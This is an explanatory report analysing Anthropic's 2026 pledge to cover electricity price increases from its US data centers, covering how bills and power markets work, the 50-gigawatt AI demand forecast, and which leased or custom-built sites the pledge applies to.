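# Anthropic's pledge to cover electricity price increases caused by its data centers

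## What Anthropic promised and how electricity bills are set

On 11 February 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, promised to cover the electricity price increases that US consumers face because of its data centers. A data center is a building that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them, and AI requires very large ones. Anthropic expects that training a single leading model will soon require gigawatts of power, and it estimated that the whole US AI sector will need at least 50 gigawatts over several years. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts and measures how fast electricity is used. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told NBC News that "the costs of powering our models should fall on Anthropic, not everyday Americans", according to Newser's *Anthropic: We'll Pay Excess AI Costs* (2026).

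Anthropic's February pledge contains four commitments. First, the company will pay for grid upgrades, the new or larger lines, substations and other equipment that utilities need to connect its data centers. Second, it will try to add net-new generation, power supply that nobody would have built or kept open without the data center's money. Until that supply is running, it will cover the price effect, the rise in what other customers pay because a data center's demand leaves less spare supply. Third, it will reduce strain on the grid, partly through curtailment, a temporary cut in a data center's power use when demand peaks. The fourth commitment is to local communities and covers jobs, cooling systems that use less water, and joint projects with local leaders.

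By then, electricity had become an election issue. Residential prices rose 7.1% in 2025, more than double the rate of inflation, and by over 20% in some states, according to Consumer Reports. In November 2025, Georgia voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates the state's utilities. *As electricity costs rise, everyone wants data centers to pick up their tab* (Levy, 2026) described towns fighting data center projects and governors turning against an industry that some of them had courted. President Trump wrote in January that data centers must "pay their own way", though his energy secretary, Chris Wright, denied that they were raising prices. Democrats in the US Senate proposed making AI companies pay for the grid capacity they require, and state senators in New York introduced a bill to halt new permits, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic vows to protect consumers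 from rising electricity costs* (2026). Microsoft and OpenAI had already made similar commitments, and the administration was drafting the White House pledge, a voluntary agreement that seven technology companies signed on 4 March. Nearly everyone agreed that the companies should pay their "fair share", but Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Levy that the term was "pretty squishy".

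### What the wording commits Anthropic to

The February pledge opens with an unconditional promise that Anthropic "will cover electricity price increases that consumers face from our data centers". The detailed commitments that follow vary considerably in how firm they are.

Anthropic made a firm commitment on grid costs, saying it "will pay for 100% of the grid upgrades needed to interconnect" its data centers. It said it would do this through higher monthly electricity charges for itself, which would include the share of costs that would otherwise be passed on to consumers. Someone with access to the utility's accounts could check this by listing the upgrades, their cost and who paid. The phrase "needed to interconnect" leaves some room for argument, since a long-distance power line may serve both a data center and a growing suburb.

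Anthropic said it "will work to bring net-new power generation online" to match the needs of its data centers. Because this is a promise of effort, the company could keep it even if a power plant fell through for lack of a permit, a turbine or a grid connection, as long as it had made a serious attempt. Anthropic also did not define "match." Supply could match demand over a whole year or in every hour, and matching it every hour is much harder.

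Reuters' *Anthropic to shoulder some costs* (2026) contains a stricter version of the pledge, in which the company would add generation "rather than buying credits or contracting for existing capacity". The distinction would matter because a company can buy certificates from a wind farm that has run for years and claim to have matched its electricity use without adding any supply. But the text on Anthropic's website in October 2026 had no such clause, so it would be unwise to hold the company to the stricter version.

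As a fallback where new generation is not yet online, Anthropic says it will "work with utilities and external experts to estimate and cover" the price effects of its demand. This could mean only that Anthropic will work on paying, but given the pledge's opening sentence, it seems fairer to read it as a promise to pay. The amount depends on an estimate because nobody can observe what prices would have been without the data center. Anthropic published no formula, named no experts and did not explain how the money would reach households. Because the fallback applies only until new generation is online, payments would seem to stop at that point, even if the new generation has not fully reversed the price increase.

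The other two commitments are less specific. "We're investing in curtailment systems" describes what the company is doing now and gives no number of megawatts or hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic promises to cover consumer electricity costs from new data center construction* reported that Anthropic would cap its consumption at peak hours, but the February pledge contains no cap. In the passage on communities, Anthropic forecasts hundreds of permanent jobs and thousands of construction jobs, but this passage has little bearing on bills.

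These commitments apply directly only to data centers that Anthropic develops with partners for its own work. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, the company is still "exploring further ways" to address price effects. It set no deadlines or budget, and its only commitment on reporting was to share updates as the work develops.

Some press accounts described a different and much smaller promise. Plautz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* that the company "will cover the full cost of the electricity used by its data centers", though the article later describes the grid commitment correctly. The headline of ITdaily's *Anthropic promises to cover energy costs for AI data centers* can be misread the same way, as can Amodei's phrase about the costs of powering models. Any utility customer pays for the electricity it uses. A 100-megawatt data center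 running constantly, at the average 2025 industrial price of 8.62 cents per kilowatt-hour, would owe about $75 million a year with or without a pledge. Anthropic also offered to pay for the increase in other people's bills.

### What a household bill pays for

Utilities charge households mainly by the kilowatt-hour, the energy that a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour. The average US residential price in 2025 was 17.30 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Factors affecting electricity prices*. At that price, a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $155.70. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, gives average cost shares of 58% for generating the power, 13% for transmission and 29% for distribution. On this bill, those shares come to about $90, $20 and $45. The split varies by utility,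 so these amounts are only an example.

Transmission lines carry power over long distances at high voltage, and distribution lines carry it along local streets at low voltage. The generation part covers both energy and capacity. Energy is the electricity itself, and its cost is largely fuel. Capacity is readiness to supply power. A plant that runs on only a few hot afternoons a year still needs staff, and someone has to pay to keep it available during the months it stands idle. The capacity price is what power plants receive for being available when demand is highest, separate from what they earn by selling energy.

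*Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), explains who controls each part of the bill. State or local regulators approve distribution charges. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sets wholesale transmission rates, which utilities generally pass directly on to their customers. How the price of generation is set depends on where the household lives. In much of the country, competing power plants sell into a regional wholesale market, which FERC oversees except in most of Texas. Elsewhere, a single utility owns both the plants and the wires, and the state regulator approves one overall rate.

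| Part of the bill | What it pays for | Who sets it in a wholesale market region | Who sets it where one utility owns the plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Fuel and other running costs of power plants | Daily auctions | State regulator, within the overall rate |
| Capacity | Plants that stand ready for peak demand | A capacity auction, in regions that hold one | State regulator, within the overall rate |
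| Transmission | High-voltage lines | FERC | Mostly the state regulator, within the overall rate |
| Distribution | Local lines, poles and substations | State or local regulator | State or local regulator |

Many bills group these parts under two headings, supply (energy and capacity) and delivery (the wires). After one recent increase, Baltimore Gas and Electric told CBS News that the supply price "is determined by energy markets; it is outside of BGE's control". Lapp (2026), the Maryland official who represents residential utility customers, similarly noted that the state regulates only the distribution charge on bills from Pepco, a utility in the Washington suburbs, while federal rates and federally supervised markets govern most of the rest. Based on the average shares above, distribution is less than a third of the bill.

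### Regulated utilities and wholesale markets

Until the 1990s, most investor-owned utilities were local monopolies that owned everything from the power plant to the meter. Many still are, mostly in the Southeast, the Northwest and much of the West, according to the National Governors Association's *Electricity Markets*. The state regulator sets such a utility's rates to cover its operating costs, its investments and a permitted profit. About a third of US electricity demand falls under this system, according to Resources for the Future's *US Electricity Markets 101*. Its weakness is that customers carry the risk of bad investments, as when South Carolina households paid for nuclear plants that were never finished.

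Elsewhere, states made the utilities sell their plants, and a regional grid operator now runs auctions. The largest of these operators is PJM, which serves more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and the District of Columbia. In the energy auction, each plant offers power at a price. The operator accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand, then pays every accepted plant the price of the most expensive offer it accepted. The capacity auction works in much the same way, except that owners bid what it costs to keep a plant available, and the operator buys enough capacity to cover the expected peak in demand plus a reserve.

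Many cases are mixed. West Virginia's utilities still own their plants under state regulation but trade in PJM's markets. Texas has an energy market but no capacity market, and relies on very high prices during shortages to attract new plants. About a quarter of Americans buy electricity from a municipal utility or a cooperative, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. A city government or an elected board usually sets their rates.

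### How a data center raises the bills of other households

Anthropic said that costly grid infrastructure and new demand that tightens the market cause the price increases. Either can raise the bill of a ratepayer (anyone who pays a utility for electricity), even one who has never used Claude and lives far from any data center.

This example of grid costs uses invented but plausible numbers. A utility spends $300 million on a line and a substation for a new 500-megawatt data center. Repayment, upkeep and profit come to $36 million a year. The utility sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year, of which the data center, running constantly, uses about 4.4 billion. If the utility spreads the cost evenly over every kilowatt-hour, the charge is 0.18 cents per kilowatt-hour. The data center then pays about $8 million a year for the equipment, and the utility's other customers pay $28 million. The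 household from the earlier example pays $1.62 more a month, which raises its transmission charge from about $20 to about $22. The $28 million is the kind of cost Anthropic meant by the shares "that would otherwise be passed onto consumers".

Utilities routinely spread costs this way, and with ordinary customers it does little harm. New data centers used to need less than 10 megawatts, roughly what existing local lines could supply. The rules for recovering costs were not designed for single customers many times that size, according to Energy Central's summary of a study by the Union of Concerned Scientists. Customers in seven PJM states are covering $4.4 billion in transmission upgrades for data centers from 2022 to 2024 alone, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy.

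Divided authority makes the problem worse. Federal rules split the cost of regional transmission lines among utilities and states, and state regulators then use a separate method to split each utility's share among its customers. The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) identifies the gap between the two methods as one way data center costs get into household bills. The gap can also shift those costs from one state to another. In a complaint to FERC, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which Lapp heads, argued that Maryland customers face billions of dollars in charges for lines they did not make necessary and will not benefit from.

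A data center can also lower rates. It helps pay for the existing grid as well as the new equipment, so the utility can spread its existing costs over more sales. In the example above, a household might pay less if the existing grid had spare capacity and the new line were cheap. This is one reason the number of data centers in a state is a poor guide to its electricity prices.

The second cause is higher demand, which can raise the price in an energy auction even if nothing new is built. Suppose the most expensive plant needed to meet demand offers power at $40 per megawatt-hour, and a new data center forces the grid operator to call on the next plant, at $44. Every buyer now pays $44 for all of its power. If that lasted all month, the household's 900 kilowatt-hours would cost $3.60 more, even though the data center might have added only 1 or 2 percent to the region's demand.

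Capacity prices have moved far more than this. PJM's price for the year that ended in May 2026 was $270 per megawatt per day, nine times the year before, and the next two auctions set prices of $329 and $333, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Data center power demands again drive record power auction prices*. If the household draws two kilowatts when regional demand peaks, its capacity would have cost less than $2 a month at the old price of about $30, compared with $20 at $329. Utilities' actual methods are more complicated, but the result is close to Lapp's estimate that two successive auctions added between $10.43 and $20.81 a month to the average residential bill, depending on the utility. Data centers caused only part of that rise. Lawson and colleagues call them one of several contributing factors in the PJM region, and Anthropic's share would be smaller still.

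Even a small part can be a large sum. PJM's 65 million people make up roughly 26 million households, and an effect of ten cents a month on each would come to about $31 million a year. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel noted that hardly any of the data centers behind the new demand are in Maryland, yet Maryland households pay the higher price because they buy in the same auction. No single utility or state regulator deals with all the people affected. Grid upgrades come with an invoice and usually one utility to pay, but the price effect does not, and Anthropic's wording about it is softer.

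Where one utility owns the plants, there may be no auction price for data center demand to raise. The utility meets the demand by burning more expensive fuel, buying power from its neighbors or building a new plant. It then asks the state regulator to add the cost to rates, which typically change only every few years. Households may notice nothing at first and then pay for decades, including for a plant that the data center turns out not to need. Anthropic described its second cause in terms of a market and did not explain how it would calculate a price effect in places without one.

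## Where the figure of 50 gigawatts comes from

The estimate that the US AI sector needs at least 50 gigawatts (GW) comes from Anthropic's policy paper *Build AI in America* (July 2025). In it, Anthropic asked the federal government to speed up permits, transmission lines and grid connections, and a large estimate of need strengthened that request. However, the company showed its reasoning and conceded that experts disagree about the exact numbers.

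### How Anthropic arrived at the number

Anthropic based the 50 GW figure partly on other organizations' forecasts. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had projected that AI computing equipment would need about 80 GW worldwide by 2028, not counting cooling, with 56 GW of that in the United States. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had projected 117 GW worldwide. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had estimated 74 to 132 GW for all US data centers, and Anthropic wrote that AI would account for most of this. The United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use, so its proportional share of RAND's figure would be a little over 50 GW.

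Anthropic gave no formula for combining these estimates. It concluded that the country "must be prepared to operate at least 50GW" for AI by 2028 to keep pace with the rest of the world. The number is a rounded minimum for staying competitive, not a forecast of what companies will manage to build.

Anthropic also estimated the total from the size of a single training run, the computation that produces a new model. It expected to use a 2 GW data center for one run in 2027 and a 5 GW data center for one in 2028. It then assumed that "a handful" of US companies would need similar capacity and put the total for training at 20 to 25 GW, which implies four or five companies. Running finished models for users, known as inference, would take roughly the same amount of power, bringing the total to 40 to 50 GW, or more if the models were used more heavily.

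The training estimate depends heavily on the 5 GW run happening on schedule. Anthropic's forecast was conditional on the country unlocking its energy potential, and the other developers and experts it cited gave a range of 2028 to 2030. If four or five companies were still using 2 GW data centers in 2028, training would need only 8 to 10 GW. Construction so far suggests some delay is likely. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, OpenAI's Stargate program had 0.3 GW running in April 2026 and should exceed 9 GW across seven US sites by 2029. That averages about 1.3 GW per site.

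The even split between training and inference may also be wrong. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), Berkeley Lab's latest national estimate, assumes that training took about 35% of the power used by AI servers in 2024 and will take about 20% in 2030. If training needed 20 to 25 GW and made up only a quarter of the total, AI would need 80 to 100 GW in all. Smaller training runs would lower the estimate and a larger share for inference would raise it, so 50 GW could be about right even if the figures for training and inference are both wrong.

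### Whether all 50 gigawatts would be new

In the February pledge, Anthropic repeated the figure but replaced the 2028 deadline with "the next several years". It did not say whether the 50 GW would come on top of what AI already uses. *New Anthropic policy ensures ratepayers do not fund AI infrastructure* (Çıtak, 2026) described the figure as 50 gigawatts of "new capacity", but Anthropic did not use the word "new". The July wording, about what the country must be ready to operate, suggests that the total includes existing data centers. The figure also covers the whole US industry, not just Anthropic's own contracted power.

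The gap between the two readings is probably around 15 GW. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that powering all the AI chips major manufacturers had sold worldwide as of 2025 would take about 30 GW. It multiplies each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. If a little under half of those chips are in the United States, American AI already had about 14 GW, and reaching 50 GW would take another 36.

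A cruder calculation gives a similar answer. Quartz (2026) reports that 451 Research, part of S&P Global, put grid demand from all US data centers at 61.8 GW in 2025. The research firm Gartner estimates that AI servers used roughly 20% of data center power that year, according to Tom's Hardware. Together these figures suggest about 12 GW for AI servers, not counting cooling.

"Capacity" can also refer to power plants. Moody's Ratings estimated that US data centers will need 45 GW of new generation through 2030, with gas supplying more than 30 GW. The estimated cost is US$110 billion, which The Straits Times' *America’s AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows* (2026) gives in Singapore dollars in its headline. The 45 GW is close to Anthropic's number, but it covers all data centers, runs two years longer and counts only new power plants.

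### What 50 gigawatts means in energy

Electricity statistics usually count energy over a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant load of 50 GW would use 438 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 438 billion kilowatt-hours. At 80% utilization, the total would be about 350 TWh, as much as 32 million households use at 900 kilowatt-hours a month each.

The United States consumed a record 4,195 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the Energy Information Administration figures in TechNews' *EIA：美國 2026、2027 年用電量續創新高，商業用電首超住宅* (2026). Running 50 gigawatts constantly would use 10.4% of that amount, and running at 80% would use 8.4%.

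Even 80% may be too high. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about half of the grid capacity they request, because they need backup equipment and time for maintenance. Training keeps chips busy, but a company that serves users needs enough servers for the busiest hour, and many of them are mostly idle the rest of the day. At 50% use, 50 GW would consume 219 TWh, or about 5% of the national total.

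The government's short-term outlook makes 2028 look early. The Energy Information Administration expects US electricity consumption to grow by 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year in 2026*, which adds up to about 160 TWh across all customers over the two years. An extra 36 GW of AI data centers running at 80% of capacity would alone need about 250 TWh. Either demand would have to jump in 2028, or the new data centers would have to run well below 80%.

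Comparing 50 GW with planned additions to generating capacity can make it look smaller than it is. Developers planned to add 86 GW in 2026 alone, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). But solar panels average only about a quarter of their rated output over a year, and batteries generate no electricity. The consulting firm ICF expects 445 GW of new capacity by 2030, most of it solar and storage, according to Howland's *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030* (2026).

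### How other forecasts compare

Most published forecasts cover all data centers, including those that store files and run websites. They also start from different evidence. Berkeley Lab estimates how many servers and chips manufacturers will ship, multiplies that by the power each one draws, and adds cooling. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, calls the lab's previous report the best technical baseline for US demand and notes that the International Energy Agency (IEA) extended its method to the whole world. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) counts existing and announced construction projects and assumes how many of them will be completed. Walton (2026) reports in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, based its demand model on chips.

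Press coverage has sometimes given only part of these ranges. In its article on the February pledge, The Decoder mentioned only that data centers could use around 12% of US electricity by 2028, which was the top of Berkeley Lab's (2025) range. The bottom was 6.7%.

| Forecast | Covers | Measures | Year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | AI only | Capacity | 2028 | At least 50 GW |
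| Berkeley Lab, December 2024 | All data centers | Energy over the year | 2028 | 325–580 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | All data centers | Energy over the year | 2028 | 464 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | All data centers | Energy over the year | 2030 | 649 TWh (range 521–843) |
| EPRI, February 2026, in Smith and colleagues | All data centers | Energy over the year | 2030 | About 390–800 TWh |
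| IEA, 2025, in Smith and colleagues | All data centers | Energy over the year | 2030 | About 430 TWh |
| 451 Research, in Quartz | All data centers | Power demand on the grid | 2030 | 134.4 GW |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026, in Walton | All data centers | Power demand | 2030 | About 118 GW |

An annual total of 649 TWh is an average of 74 GW. If data centers use 50% of their grid connection capacity on average, they would need 148 GW of connections. The forecasts from 451 Research and BloombergNEF fall between those two figures, so they probably describe something closer to peak demand than to average demand. Under the same 50% assumption, Berkeley Lab's older range of 325 to 580 TWh converts to the 74 to 132 GW that Anthropic cited.

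Anthropic's figure covers only AI, so it should be compared with AI's share of data center demand. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of data center electricity in 2030. Applying that share to their 2028 total, which probably overstates AI's share in 2028, and adding 14% for cooling and power losses gives about 290 TWh. AI data centers would need about 42 GW of capacity to use that much electricity if they ran at 80% of capacity on average, or 66 GW at 50%. Anthropic's 50 GW is therefore a reasonable estimate for 2028, but the result depends on the rate of use, which nobody has measured well.

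### Why forecasts miss

Forecasts that rely on requests for grid connections tend to be too high. A developer that wants one 500-megawatt data center may apply to three utilities and build wherever it can connect first, so all three utilities plan for the same 500 megawatts. Some developers apply before they have land, financing or a tenant. Serious applicants also tend to ask for more power than they will use, because they want a safety margin and room to expand.

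Real projects also fall through. *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (Gearino, 2026) lists community opposition, energy supply and business fundamentals as obstacles, and Canary Media notes that some analysts expect developers to delay or abandon a meaningful share of planned projects. Others will draw less from the grid than their size suggests. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* reports that the research firm Cleanview found a third of planned data centers would have their own power supply, mostly gas.

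Yet forecasts have often been too low. Anthropic cited a 2023 forecast from Schneider Electric, an equipment maker, that AI data centers would need 14 to 19 GW worldwide by 2028. Epoch AI's estimate for chips sold as of 2025 is already well above that. BloombergNEF raised its forecast of US data center demand in 2035 from 106 to 194 GW in seven months, according to *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026). EPRI's latest range is 60% higher than its 2024 estimate, which Quartz attributes to newly announced projects. Some of those projects may be speculative, so a higher forecast does not prove that the old one was too low.

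Counting chips avoids duplicate requests but introduces other errors. The market data that Berkeley Lab buys now show up to half as many AI chips shipping in 2030 as earlier editions did, while expected revenue has risen, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips. The IEA uses a similar method, but its estimate for 2030 is a third lower than Berkeley Lab's, partly because the two assume different shipments. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith 2025) advised that chip orders and buildings under construction can support a forecast for three or four years, and that longer forecasts are much more speculative. Anthropic's 2028 target was just within that limit.

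Even current consumption is uncertain. Berkeley Lab's figures imply about 234 TWh for US data centers in 2025, while a report that Canary Media cites puts the total at nearly 313 TWh.

### Who pays when a forecast is wrong

Utilities have to order equipment and start building years before the demand arrives. Moody's figures imply a cost of about $2.4 billion for each gigawatt of new generation. Suppose a regulated utility builds one gigawatt for data centers that never open. If repayment, upkeep and profit come to 12% of the cost each year, as in the earlier example of a new line and substation, the annual bill would be about $290 million. For a utility that sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year, that adds about 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $13 a month for a household that uses 900. The utility could sell some of the surplus power, and contracts can require the developer to pay, but the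 remaining cost would fall on other customers.

In a wholesale market, investors carry more of the risk that a new plant won't be needed. But customers can still pay for an inflated forecast, because it leads a grid operator such as PJM to buy more capacity, which can raise the capacity price before any new data center opens. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, wants states to shield ratepayers from "speculation and overprojection". It also wants FERC to maintain a national database of proposed data centers, which would make duplicate requests easier to find.

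Building too little is also expensive. PJM's capacity auction for 2028/2029 fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours* (2026). Howland reported ICF's finding that neither PJM nor ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has spare capacity for demand growth beyond 2027. Shortages like these push prices up, so a regulator who refuses to build for doubtful demand may not save households money.

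## Deciding which data centers the promise covers

Before Anthropic can pay for grid upgrades or price effects, it has to decide which buildings count as "our data centers". In its February pledge, it made direct commitments only for sites it develops with partners for its own workloads, not for leased capacity, which is computing or space it rents in existing data centers.

There are practical reasons for drawing the line there. A company that helps plan a data center can negotiate with the utility before construction starts, and it can measure the whole building's power use. When a tenant arrives later, the landlord has already agreed terms with the utility, and the tenant may share the building with others. The tenant can also argue that someone else would have rented the space anyway, so its arrival added little demand. That argument is reasonable for a tenant with a few rows of servers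 but much weaker for one that reserves gigawatts for a decade, because developers rely on such contracts to borrow and build.

The word "existing" is also a problem because much of the capacity Anthropic has reserved has not been built yet. Suppose Amazon opens a data center in 2028 to meet its contract with Anthropic. Anthropic would not have leased capacity in an existing data center, but it may not have helped develop the new one either. The pledge's wording does not settle such cases, which may involve several gigawatts.

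### Who holds the contract with the utility

Anthropic gets its computing power mainly from sites built for it, long leases with developers, and cloud companies. It is rarely the utility's customer in any of these arrangements.

The best-known custom-built sites come from a plan Anthropic announced in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in data centers in Texas and New York, with more sites to follow. Its partner is Fluidstack, a company that builds and runs AI computing facilities. Typically, a landlord owns the land and the grid connection, Fluidstack leases and operates the building, and Anthropic uses the computers. Many of the landlords are current or former bitcoin miners, who had secured large grid connections before AI companies wanted them. The landlord normally signs the contract with the utility and passes the cost down the chain.

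Anthropic described a broader version of this approach, Anthropic Direct, in its October 2026 IPO prospectus. According to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, its partners secure the land, power and facilities and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases what it needs from them. Anthropic still bears some of the electricity risk. It guaranteed up to $500 million of one US landlord's power contract, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, and some of its agreements run for 20 years and pass on fuel costs without a cap.

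Anthropic can also lease directly from a developer. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, the former bitcoin miner TeraWulf has agreed to lease Anthropic about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus for 20 years, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. Here too the developer would usually hold the utility contract and charge the tenant for power.

When Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company signs the contract with the utility. The price Anthropic pays includes the cost of electricity, but Anthropic may never see the utility's bill.

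These arrangements complicate the promise to pay for grid upgrades "through increases to our monthly electricity charges". At a custom-built site, the utility would charge the landlord, and Anthropic's money would have to reach the landlord through one or two private leases. A regulator could see what the landlord paid, but would need the leases to confirm that Anthropic had reimbursed it. At a cloud site, Anthropic would have to pay the cloud company or find another way to compensate households. If the cloud company had already covered the same costs under its own pledge, the two companies would also need to avoid paying for them twice.

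### The sites Anthropic named

The February pledge names no sites. A spokesperson told The Register that Mitchell County, Texas, and Niagara County, New York, were "examples of data center communities where these commitments apply", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its datacenters won't spike your leccy bill*. The spokesperson said Anthropic also has a data center in southeast Louisiana. Briefly counts all three as covered, which seems fair, but it is wrong to describe them as data centers that Anthropic owns.

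The Texas site is probably Barber Lake in Colorado City. Cipher Mining developed it, and it should supply 168 megawatts to computers. Anthropic planned to open its Fluidstack sites during 2026. 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛* reports that some were in use by September but does not identify them.

The site in Niagara County is Lake Mariner, which TeraWulf developed beside a former coal plant in Barker. Its three AI buildings should supply about 360 megawatts to computers. According to Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*, on 23 July 2026 the first building looked complete and had probably been running since May, the second still lacked some backup generators, and workers were installing coolers on the roof of the third. Epoch AI put the site's computing power at 42 megawatts, so most of the planned capacity was not yet running.

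Hut 8 is developing a campus near St. Francisville, Louisiana, north of Baton Rouge. The site will draw 330 megawatts, with 245 megawatts available for computing and most of the rest used for cooling and other overhead. Hut 8 hopes to expand it to a gigawatt. Fluidstack will lease and operate the campus, Anthropic will supply Google's chips, and computing should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

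Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, makes a useful comparison because Anthropic is its main user.

| Site | Developer | Size | Electricity supplier | Type of market | State of construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell County, Texas | Cipher Mining | 168 MW for computers | Probably a retailer that the customer chooses | Energy auctions, no capacity auction | Planned to open in 2026 |
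| Niagara County, New York | TeraWulf | About 360 MW for computers | New York State Electric & Gas is the local utility | Energy and capacity auctions | One of three buildings running in July 2026 |
| Southeast Louisiana | Hut 8 | 245 MW for computers, 330 MW from the grid | Entergy | Regulated utility that owns power plants | First computing due in spring 2027 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | About 1.1 GW | Indiana Michigan Power | Regulated utility that owns power plants and trades in PJM | Running |

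The three named sites are in three different kinds of market, so Anthropic will need more than one method to estimate its effect on prices.

New Carlisle is about as large as the three named sites will be together. Amazon built it, owns the chips and deals with the utility. But Amazon designed the campus largely around Anthropic's models, so one could say that Anthropic worked with a partner to develop a data center for its own workloads. The spokesperson did not mention New Carlisle, although it was already running in February. The named sites were only examples, so the omission doesn't prove that New Carlisle is excluded, but it is safer to assume that the direct commitments don't cover it. In that case, other Indiana Michigan Power customers rely on Amazon's agreement with the utility and the state regulator's decisions for protection.

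### How much of Anthropic's power is covered

The Information, a technology news site, added up Anthropic's announced deals and found at least 14.8 gigawatts signed between October 2025 and early September 2026, on top of the 1 or 2 gigawatts the company already had. This count, which Parekh (2026) summarizes in *AI*, is the most detailed public breakdown. Amazon and Google account for 11 gigawatts and Microsoft for about one. Lambda and Nscale, two smaller cloud companies, will supply at least 0.46 gigawatts.

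SpaceX is another large supplier. Anthropic rents computing at the company's Colossus data centers on the border of Tennessee and Mississippi, which have more than a gigawatt of computing power, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. These data centers are the clearest example of leased capacity because SpaceX had built them for its own AI unit.

If SpaceX supplies about one gigawatt, subtracting that and the cloud contracts from Anthropic's 14.8 gigawatts of contracted power leaves roughly 1.3 gigawatts for custom-built sites and direct leases. Adding up the known sites gives a similar figure. The three named sites should supply about 0.77 gigawatts to computers, and the Kentucky campus brings the total to 1.17. Based on that total, the pledge covers about 8% of the contracted power.

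The share could be higher, depending on how one reads several contracts.

| What counts as covered | Capacity | Share of 15 GW |
|---|---|---|
| The three named sites | 0.8 GW | 5% |
| The above and TeraWulf's Kentucky campus | 1.2 GW | 8% |
| The above and preliminary leases for sites that Anthropic would run | 2.2 GW | 15% |
| The above and New Carlisle | 3.3 GW | 22% |

The promise probably covers the Kentucky campus, because TeraWulf is still building it and Anthropic has leased it directly. But the lease came after the February pledge, so the spokesperson could not have named it. It is less clear whether the promise covers Anthropic's preliminary leases. *Anthropic turns to Google to back massive data center push* describes more than a dozen of these for US sites, with a combined capacity above one gigawatt. Anthropic may not complete them all, and some may overlap with deals it has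 since announced.

Theseus Infrastructure is also hard to place in this count. Anthropic, Macquarie Asset Management and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, set it up in August to develop data centers and lease them to Anthropic (Macquarie, 2026). The partners will choose the sites together and design each building for Anthropic's needs, which fits the pledge's description of covered sites almost exactly. However, the announcement calls Anthropic the "anchor tenant", so a building could also have other tenants. Anthropic would then have to decide whether to cover the whole building or only its own part.

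Some of the 11 gigawatts from Amazon and Google may also be covered. Anthropic agreed in April to buy several gigawatts of Google's chips, and the Louisiana project shows that such chips can be installed in buildings developed for Anthropic. If 2.5 of the 11 gigawatts were in buildings of that kind, coverage would rise from 1.2 to 3.7 gigawatts, or about 25%. A range of 5% to 25% therefore seems reasonable, and the contracts known so far make the lower half more likely.

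The share of power in use today is smaller. Parekh cites a projection by Measured AI, a construction newsletter, that Anthropic's capacity would grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and over 15 in 2028. The 42 megawatts at Lake Mariner in July were less than 1% of the 2026 figure. If the whole Texas site had also been running, the share would have been about 4%. So most of the electricity Anthropic uses in 2026 is outside its direct commitments.

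The location of much of the capacity is also unclear. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) links only 5.9 to 9.6 of the 15 gigawatts to specific sites. For the rest, outsiders cannot tell which utility will supply the power or whose bills might rise. Anthropic's promise concerns American consumers, but some of the capacity may be outside the United States, since the company has deals in Norway and Canada. The group, which studies the environmental effects of data centers, also estimates that on-site gas plants will supply about 2.5 gigawatts of Anthropic's power.

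### What the securities filings add

Anthropic's filings confirm that it plans to rely more on dedicated sites, but they are less useful for estimating how much power the pledge covers. At 30 June 2026, the company had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. These leases start between 2026 and 2028. It had also committed to at least $265.6 billion of purchases. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, so other companies are paying for most of the construction.

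The $321.4 billion in leases may cover chips as well as buildings, so it is not a reliable measure of the value of data centers built for Anthropic. Forlini reports $125.2 billion of rent over five years under Anthropic Direct, and Global Data Center Hub notes that Anthropic's equipment leases from the chip company Broadcom also run for five years. Cloud contracts can also count as leases if they give the customer control of particular machines. A dollar of leases therefore does not correspond to a fixed amount of power at covered sites.

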